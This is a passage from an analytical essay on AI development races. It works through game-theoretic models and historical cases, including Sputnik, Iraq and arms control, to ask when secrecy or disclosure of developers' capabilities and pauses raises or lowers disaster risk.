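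The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The average gap between two randomly set capabilities is μ/3, so when μ = 1 the average safety level is one third and the risk is about 67 per cent. When μ = 2, a quarter of races have a lead of at least 1, so the leader can be completely safe, and the risk across all races falls to about 42 per cent.

Public information does make some races safer. When μ = 1, the risk without information is 50 per cent in every race. With public information it is 1 − Δ, which is lower if the lead, Δ, is more than 0.5. Only a quarter of races have such a large lead, and nearly all the others become more dangerous.

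With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, which comes to *x*/2 here. Weak teams take the most risk, because cutting corners is their best chance of winning. The formulas give these results for two teams with *e* = 1:

| Range of capability (μ) | Disaster risk with no information | With private information | With public information |
|---|---|---|---|
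| 0.5 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

A company cannot create the no-information condition by keeping secrets from its rivals, because it would still know its own capability, so the column for no information is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the condition was fairly realistic, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It is less realistic for companies that score each new model on many tests, though they may still not know how much work remains.

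Hiding capabilities from rivals can only achieve the private condition, so the benefit of secrecy is the difference between the last two columns: nothing when μ is 1 or less, about 8 percentage points when μ = 2, and about 15 when μ = 4. The difference appears because a weak winner is rarer than a close race. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public information it takes large risks whenever the two teams are close, even if both are strong.

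### Less hostile rivals and more crowded races

The case for secrecy also depends on how hostile the teams are. If *e* falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the risk is about 56 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. A leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead can now take every precaution, because the runner-up would rather let it win safely than gamble on beating it. With private information, the leader doesn't know it is that far ahead. When μ = 2, private information is slightly safer again, with a risk of 19 per cent compared with 23 per cent.

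*Racing to the Precipice* gives qualified advice about secrecy, though people tend to remember it for its warning about too much information. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and cutting corners strongly affects who wins, and keeping it secret when capability or enmity is higher. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

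The number of teams matters too. With five teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 60 per cent with no information and 67 per cent with either private or public information. Going from two teams to five raises the risk far more than letting the teams see each other's capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a different model, in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

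### Races that the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to allow for it. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, as before, and state 1 wins with probability

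1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, whatever the states do. As *m* grows, a small advantage in performance matters more, until the better performer is certain to win.

Suppose two equally capable states both start with complete safety, and enmity is 0.9. Each has an expected payoff of 0.55, because half the time it wins and gets 1, and half the time it loses and gets 0.1. Now one state cuts its safety to 0.9. If *m* = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent, which doesn't make up for the extra danger, and its payoff falls to 0.54. If *m* = 10, its chance of winning rises to 73 per cent and its payoff to about 0.68. The other state has the same reason to cut its safety, and if each knows the other's capability, both end up with safety of only about 0.22.

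A race is likely to be less decisive when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive when the remaining steps are clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was hard to predict how much progress a given effort would produce. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long the remaining work would take.

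Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has less to fear. States that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In the main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. This threshold is specific to those values. As in the earlier model, a state that doesn't know even its own capability is always at least as safe as one that does.

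The balance shifts because closely matched rivals respond strongly to how much luck affects the outcome. When two states know that they are level, a small cut in safety greatly raises a state's chance of winning a decisive race but barely changes it in an indecisive one, so both become much more careful as *m* falls. With private information, most of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and expect a typical rival to be stronger, and these states change their behaviour more slowly as *m* falls.

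A related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that a laggard may not hold back even when it knows it is far behind. The laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up, but only if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Openness is therefore least reliable at calming a race between bitter rivals of similar strength.

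### Evidence from history and from an experiment

Of the four historical cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model, Sputnik is the clearest example of disclosure speeding up a race. Before October 1957, the American government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch, he made the delayed American programme a priority again. An American attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. But Sputnik embarrassed the United States publicly, so the case doesn't show that a confidential disclosure between governments would have had the same effect.

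Their example of secrecy preventing a race is weaker. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a small gap with a capable leader. But the two adversaries they name, the United States and the Soviet Union, already had enormous arsenals and didn't need to race South Africa, whether or not they knew about its weapons.

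The other two cases involve large gaps. Most states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to compete, though they also received help with peaceful nuclear technology and risked retaliation if they built weapons. In the missile race of the late 1950s, the Soviet Union hid its true numbers while boasting about them, and the United States hurried to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of the Soviet position can't explain most of the build-up.

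There is also a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they know their position in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

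This is weak evidence that learning of a rival's lead can make a laggard reckless. Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses was supported, and they found these patterns in a later, exploratory analysis. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). They also did not compare players who could see their opponent's position with players who could not, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have helped.

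### What the models leave out

Teams in both models choose their safety level once, so they cannot slow down for a while, see whether their rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. This matters because knowing a rival's position can help competitors restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep development slow enough for safety work to catch up, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

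The models also assume that rivals make no agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which firms promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less of the prize and the losers also value some of what it gives away.

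Suppose two firms with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 pledge half the prize, and each considers the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, the pledge lowers effective enmity from 1 to 0.625. A firm that leads by 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the average risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, so both would benefit from signing the pledge before they knew who was ahead.

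Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, and that this knowledge often gives them more reason to join. So openness can be dangerous if rivals can only race, but useful if they can make a deal. But somebody has to enforce the deal, and a winner with extremely powerful AI might be able to ignore a court.

Another assumption is that every team knows how safe its AI will be. If a team chooses *s* = 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended. A real developer has to estimate this chance, and may be badly wrong if only a few people have checked its reasoning. The models also omit outside reviewers who might find mistakes without slowing the developer down.

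Even modest help from reviewers could cancel out the benefit of secrecy. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33.3 per cent with private information and 41.7 per cent with public information. If publishing capabilities attracted reviewers who prevented a fifth of the disasters, the risks would be equal. When μ = 1, the risks are already equal, so preventing any disasters would make openness safer. This assumes that reviewers could find the relevant flaws and that the teams would not respond to the help by taking fewer precautions.

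In these models, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is, and it is never deceived. In practice, secrecy leaves room for exaggerated claims that a rival is ahead. Suppose a leader with *e* = 1 is 0.5 ahead, but intelligence reports lead it to believe that its lead is only 0.1. If it follows the rule for public information, it will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues list preventing such mistakes among the benefits of openness.

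In the basic versions of both models, only the winner poses a danger. A developer in second place can also lose control of an AI model or let thieves steal it, possibly before anybody has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's safety also matters. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With no information and maximum enmity, each state's chosen safety level falls by half if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, unless it was already at the cap. The extension makes races more dangerous under all three information conditions, so secrecy alone does not solve the problem.

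### Which disclosures could intensify a race

The models are a good reason to doubt that more openness between competitors is always safer. If two hostile developers are nearly level and a small advantage would decide the result, telling each how close the other is could lead both to cut precautions, even if neither learned anything about the other's methods. This risk is a stronger objection to Kokotajlo's proposals than the worry about giving rivals a roadmap, because he wants to publish capabilities while keeping most methods secret.

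How much this applies to AI depends on how decisive the race is, which is difficult to measure. At present, several companies can earn money from similar models, and being a few weeks late is not ruinous. The race would be more decisive if the first company to automate its research could use that lead to keep pulling ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against believing hype about rapid progress, partly because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast is less reassuring after the acceleration METR measured in 2026, but faster progress does not by itself mean that a small lead will decide the outcome.

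The result applies only to what competitors know about each other, so it gives no reason to hide a dangerous capability from regulators or staff. Rivals would learn little even from some public disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can publish what their competitors already know with little or no harm to their competitive position.

The models don't justify a secret sprint either. They compare races in which every competitor has the same kind of information, and they treat capabilities as fixed. A developer that hides its own progress while watching its rivals doesn't fit the first assumption, and one that uses secrecy to develop faster doesn't fit the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model states that choose what to reveal or that spy on each other. Such choices can themselves give information away. If a company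 that usually announces its breakthroughs goes quiet, its rivals may conclude that it has nothing to announce, or that it has something too valuable to mention.

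## Why a pause that rivals cannot see is hard to keep

A company that goes quiet might also have slowed down or stopped. Its rivals would like to know, because they may be willing to do the same. The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues leave this possibility out. They deal with hidden positions, which are levels of capability that rivals cannot observe. An unseen pause is instead a hidden action, which is a choice to race, slow down or stop that rivals cannot observe, or observe only after a delay.

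Hidden actions can keep firms in a race that all of them want to leave. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh explain how. In one paper's model, firms can only stop for good, while in the other's they can slow down and speed up again.

### Two firms that would rather stop together

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. They assume that a firm that stops cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and its probability depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Developing the technology creates this risk but using it does not, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and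 they keep earning money from what they have built.

A firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the danger is small compared with the profits from further progress. When the danger is large, it wants to stop only if its rival does too. A firm that stops alone loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the disaster can still happen.

Suppose first that each firm sees the other stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race then has a ceiling, which neither firm will pass. To find it, they ask how far a firm would go if its rival's technology were frozen at the current level. That is the most optimistic view a firm can take of its own prospects, and even this firm stops once

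(percentage growth in its profit from further progress) = (rate of disaster).

If further progress would raise its profit by 10 per cent a year, for example, it stops when the danger reaches 10 per cent a year.

At the ceiling, a firm would want to stop if its rival had stopped. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and follow. Ending the race at that point is worth more than continuing, so neither goes further.

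A ceiling on the technology does not make it safe. Suppose that the risk of disaster starts at 1 per cent a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and that progress raises profits by 10 per cent a year. The firms reach the ceiling after about 4.6 years, with a 16 per cent cumulative risk of disaster by then. They accept this risk because they count only their own profits.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

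Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, the time a firm takes to learn that its rival has stopped. The lag is random, with an average of 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster news. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

During the lag, the technology of a firm that stops first stands still while its rival's improves, and the rival's work could still cause a disaster. The table gives the value of each outcome in one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, taking a year as the unit of time. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent a year, and future profits lose value at 10 per cent a year. The example assumes extreme danger, with a disaster expected after about one year of racing.

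| Outcome | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10.0 |
| It stops first, and its rival learns after 3 months on average | 7.7 |
| It stops first, and its rival learns after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
| It stops first, and its rival learns after 15 years on average | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and its rival never learns | 0.7 |
| Both firms race for ever | 1.2 |

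If the average lag is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Each firm then has good reason to race because it expects the other to race, and disaster is certain. This makes endless racing self-enforcing, even though both firms would get eight times as much by stopping together. They might still manage to stop at the same moment, but neither can bring that about alone.

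A real company would surely notice in less than fifteen years. The threshold is long here because a disaster is so close that almost any chance of preventing it is worth taking. It is shorter for firms that are less patient or face less danger. For example, if firms discount the future at 50 per cent a year, the disaster rate is 60 per cent a year and they lose only 10 per cent a year to a rival's progress, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a threshold of just under ten months.

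Faster detection makes it worthwhile to stop first, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, because the second firm to stop has better technology and knows that its rival has stopped. So each firm waits for the other to stop first, in what economists call a war of attrition.

This contest is short when firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped. With an average lag of three months in the example above, waiting is worth 8.9 to a firm whose rival has already stopped, while stopping first is worth 7.7. A firm can therefore gain about 1.2 by outlasting its rival. But each firm loses about 0.6 for every month that both keep racing, so a two-month stalemate would cancel that gain. A shorter lag reduces the gain but not the monthly loss.

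Fudenberg and Koh conclude that, once detection is fast enough, the firms pass the ceiling by an expected amount of the same order as the average lag. The overshoot therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag, though it could be several times longer.

### How faster news can hurt before it helps

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. They measure trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The executives of a crazy firm need not think they are being reckless, since they would behave the same way if they sincerely believed the danger was small.

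There are three zones of trust. The percentages in the table apply to the same numerical example with an average detection lag of two years.

| Zone | Probability that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Below about 9% | Both firms always race for ever |
| Intermediate trust | About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race for ever |
| High trust | Above about 17% | Rational firms may still stop together, and are unlikely to race for ever |

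In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, this limit is about 4 per cent. It applies only when both firms are in fact rational. If one is not, a disaster follows whatever the other does, so mistaken trust does not prevent it.

These thresholds are low because the example assumes extreme danger. They would be higher for firms that thought they had more to gain from racing. Still, the comparison suggests that doubts about a rival's intentions do more damage than slow news alone, because low trust makes endless racing unavoidable, while slow news only makes it possible.

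Faster detection can make things worse. Suppose a firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes three years on average, the two firms could agree on a date and both stop on it. Either firm could cheat by racing on until it confirmed that the other had stopped, but the long lag would mean years of extra danger, so a rational firm would rather stop as agreed.

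If the lag falls to 18 months, each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, so each is tempted to let the other stop first. The agreement collapses, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If the lag falls further, to six months, a firm can stop first without any agreement, because a rational rival will find out quickly enough to follow.

This reversal happens only when trust is low. In the example, once firms give each other more than about a 12 per cent chance of being rational, faster detection never pushes them into the low zone. Partial improvements in detection can therefore backfire between rivals that deeply distrust each other, but this is a poor argument for keeping pauses secret.

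### Slowing down without stopping

Most executives who talk about restraint want to keep developing capabilities, but at a lower speed that safety work can match. This is called pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models it with two firms, each of which can choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The leading firm's capability poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up. This assumption is harsher than the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger ends as soon as both firms stop.

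In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level advance together at speed *g* once they reach the safety threshold. If they have gone slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Pacing fails if the firms start too far above the threshold, because the wait would be so long that both would rather carry on.

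Which equilibrium is possible depends on the danger. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare α and β with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold as costly as it really is.

| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
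| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the danger is smaller than this, they prefer to race even if they trust each other completely. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is greater than this, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

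Between the limits, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader considers slowing down while its rival catches up. If the rival would then match its pace, both are permanently safe. If the rival would keep racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

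Pacing is easier when safety research is faster, when the firms are more patient, and when the danger is greater, because the firms then lose more by racing. The firms can also enforce pacing themselves if each keeps to speed *g* as long as the other does, and races forever if the other starts racing. This threat only works if each firm can see when its rival has started racing.

### A head start that rivals discover too late

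Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if rivals observe a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag of *L*. A firm that secretly changes from speed *g* to full speed has the whole lag before its rival notices and starts racing too. By then it is ahead by

*L* × (1 − *g*),

and it keeps that lead, because its rival can go no faster than full speed.

Secrecy is most tempting when the agreed speed is far below what the firms could manage. For example, if safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to half speed gains 1.5 months of full-speed progress in a three-month lag and 4.5 months in a nine-month lag. Those lags are the two ends of Kokotajlo's guess. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the gains would be only 0.3 and 0.9 months.

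When the danger is below the lower limit in the table above, pacing is impossible however short the lag is. When it is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. If the danger is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here.

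The formula for the maximum lag can be applied to a less extreme, hypothetical case. Suppose that *g* = 0.5, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 20 per cent, and that the firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. The danger is constant whenever the leader is above the safety threshold.

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
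|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 10.5% a year | 3 months |
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | About 3 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any |

In this case, a lag of three to nine months prevents pacing only when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But the lag that firms can tolerate shrinks as everything else speeds up. If profits, impatience and danger all ran five times as fast, every lag in the table would be a fifth as long, and 13 months would become about two and a half. A company that used AI to speed up its own research would therefore make pacing harder to keep, even if it announced its models as promptly as before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds a similar effect between states, where computing power that keeps growing during a pause leaves each side less time to respond to a secret advance.

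Firms that want to pace their development can benefit from promising to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outside specialists such as METR who follow a company's research from within. But an evaluator shortens the time rivals take to detect progress only if those rivals hear the results. If an evaluator took as long as METR did at Anthropic, detection would still lag by months.

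### Hiding a position and hiding an action

These results are compatible with the finding that ignorance can make a race safer, because they concern a different kind of ignorance. A leader that doesn't know its rival's position may take precautions that it would abandon if it saw how close the rival was. Secrecy about actions does harm because a firm that can't see its rival holding back can't respond by doing the same.

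A company can often reveal what it has done without revealing how advanced its technology is. For example, an inspector might confirm that the company has trained no new large model since March without disclosing how good its best model is. *Racing to Ruin* gives this idea some support. In that paper, a firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when, so it doesn't know how advanced the rival's technology is. Past the ceiling, knowing that the rival has stopped is enough to make the firm stop immediately, whatever it believes about the rival's position.

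Separating a rival's actions from its position is harder when firms slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms observe a rival's capability to learn how fast it is moving, so they also learn its position. Position also matters in its own right when one firm is ahead, because a leader considering whether to wait for a follower has to know how long it would wait. If the gap is large, waiting may not be worthwhile.

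For two hostile developers that are nearly level, the most useful disclosure would show whether each is keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how close the race is. This is an inference, not a result from any of the models, because none of them combines unknown starting positions with the option of pausing.

### More firms, other motives and leaks

Each of Fudenberg and Koh's two models has two firms. The ceiling under perfect observation also holds for larger groups, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. With detection lags, a larger group seems harder to coordinate, since the danger remains if even one firm races unseen.

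Economists also disagree about how much one company achieves by slowing down openly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a scenario in which three laboratories each devote half their computing power to making their models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one laboratory cuts that share to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk then falls to 57 per cent, whereas a rule binding all three would cut it to 6 per cent. These figures depend on illustrative assumptions, including the 75 per cent risk.

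The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But competitors are unlikely to be convinced by restraint that they cannot see.

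The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that executives who also care about harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back. The firms in the model also agree about how dangerous the technology is. If two real companies disagree, the one that sees less danger may keep racing even with perfect information about its rival.

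The models leave out leaks and spying. A rival that hires away a researcher might learn of a secret race months before the first new AI model appears, which would make cheating less attractive. But leaks might be a poor guide to whether a company has stopped, because no single employee of a company that keeps its teams separate can be sure that no secret project exists.

In the model with hidden internal systems, a new system is also assumed to be harmless until the company deploys it. That assumption is probably wrong, because METR lists dangers inside a laboratory, including theft and loss of control. If internal models are already dangerous, secret racing is riskier for the company, which may discourage some firms, but it also exposes everyone else to a danger they cannot see or respond to.

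### What the companies' statements tell their rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about pausing: would he support it if he could be sure that all his rivals would stop as well? "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer this as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, and it closely resembles the case in their model where each firm would stop if the other did. The question assumed that Hassabis would know what his competitors were doing, but companies lack that knowledge.

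Amodei's September call for pacing went further, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that more than 1,300 people had also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Executives' calls for restraint may increase trust. If Altman had thought that Amodei would race no matter what, hearing Amodei call for restraint might change his mind. But a company that planned to race in secret would also want its rivals to slow down, and could say the same things. Rivals can verify that the executives spoke, but they learn little from this about how the companies then divided their chips between research and customers.

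A company's support for a binding rule may be more believable than a promise to slow down alone, because the rule can be in the company's own interest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. A profit-seeking company might therefore sincerely want a rule that covered everyone and still refuse to slow down first.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' main joint commitment so far. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an oversight committee on the board. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no limit on speed and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Audits might make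 each company safer, but rivals wouldn't learn from them whether it had slowed down.

### What a rival could check about a pause

A company's announcement that it has paused something gives its rivals more information than a speech about pacing does, but how much more depends on what it has paused.

| What the company says it has paused | What rivals could check from outside | What they could not see |
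|---|---|---|
| The release of a model | Whether customers can use it | Whether staff are using it, or training its successor |
| One large training run | Very little, except perhaps a change in a data centre's power use | Whether the chips have moved to another run or to experiments |
| All training of its most capable models | Whether new models stop appearing, after a lag of months | Whether research for the next model continues |

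Postponing a release is not a pause in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, since the company's capability can keep growing. It may even lengthen the detection lag, because competitors usually learn what a company has built from its releases. Stopping a training run is a real change in behaviour, but outsiders may not notice it if the company uses the same chips for something else.

A short pause can also end before rivals have time to confirm it and respond. For example, a company might stop training for two weeks when its rivals need three months to confirm that it has stopped. The pause may still help the company, which can use the time to repair its security or investigate a model that has misbehaved. But a company that pauses to fix its own problem hasn't offered to stay stopped if others stop, and its competitors may treat the pause as a chance to catch up.

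Rivals would also need to know when the pause ended. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can never start again, so its rivals need to be told only once. A real company could stop in good faith, let an evaluator confirm it and resume a month later. If the evaluator had checked once and left, rivals would get no warning that training had resumed. For competitors to match a pause safely, the evaluator would have to stay for as long as it lasted and tell them promptly if training began again.

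## Suspected state programmes: preventive attack and the limits of inspection

A company that suspects a rival of racing in secret can race harder, hire away the rival's staff or ask a regulator to step in. A government can also sabotage or bomb a foreign project on suspicion alone, so a concealed state programme can lead to war even if it is failing, and a state can be attacked for a programme it doesn't have.

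### Why a state might attack without proof

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build up a military, not from economic growth. A state can hide such a decision, and their explanation of preventive war depends on this:

1. A new weapon would shift the balance of power so far that a rival would rather fight now than face it.
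2. If the rival could see the programme begin, it would threaten to attack. The threat would be credible, so the programme would never begin and there would be no war.
3. If the programme might go unseen, a state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and then reveal it when it is too late to object.
4. The rival knows this, so finding nothing does not fully reassure it.
5. The rival may therefore attack without conclusive evidence, and the state it attacks may have no programme.

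A simplified example with invented numbers shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose a government would lose 10 units if its rival finished the weapon, and 2 units by launching an attack that prevents this. The government does better by attacking whenever the chance that a programme exists is above 2/10, or 20 per cent. At that threshold, four attacks in five would hit a state that is building nothing. If the weapon were more decisive and the government would lose 40 units, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, and 19 attacks in 20 would be mistakes.

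The suspected state also chooses whether to build. Suppose the weapon is worth 10 to it, running a programme costs 1, and it loses 10 if attacked. The government attacks whenever it detects a programme. If it attacked only then, the suspect would build in secret as long as detection was unlikely enough. If it always attacked, the suspect would have no reason to build, and the attacks would achieve nothing. Neither policy is stable, so the government sometimes attacks even when it has found nothing.

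| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance of attack when the government has found nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% |
| Above 45% | None, and the suspect does not build |

Detection doesn't have to be perfect to keep the peace here, but it has to be good enough that building a programme isn't worth the risk. Below that level, better intelligence makes attacks without proof less frequent, but four in five of them still hit a state with no programme.

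*Known Unknowns* concerns doubt about whether a programme exists. Doubt about how much a programme would matter may make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and war is less common than in models where they know those shifts in advance. A government might be unsure both whether its rival has a secret AI project and what the finished system could do to its army, and the second doubt is a reason to wait before attacking.

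### The invasion of Iraq

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq, which was largely an attempt to end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had no such weapons by then and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The United States had reasons to be suspicious of Iraq. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. For years afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme, which came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because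 they knew Iraq was good at hiding things.

Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman counter that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, at a small cost compared with the war, and point out that American investigators did establish the truth after the invasion. In their view, Saddam refused such inspections because of what else the inspectors would have learned.

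Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about inspections. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

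### Enough inspection to reassure, but not enough to expose

Coe and Vaynman generalise from this problem to two requirements for an arms control deal. The transparency requirement is that monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring does not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

In their model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. Each secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and a successful one becomes obvious. Let *S* be the total value that a deal saves the two states, *G* the builder's gain from success compared with being punished, and δ the weight on payoffs one period ahead. Monitoring can deter cheating if

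δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

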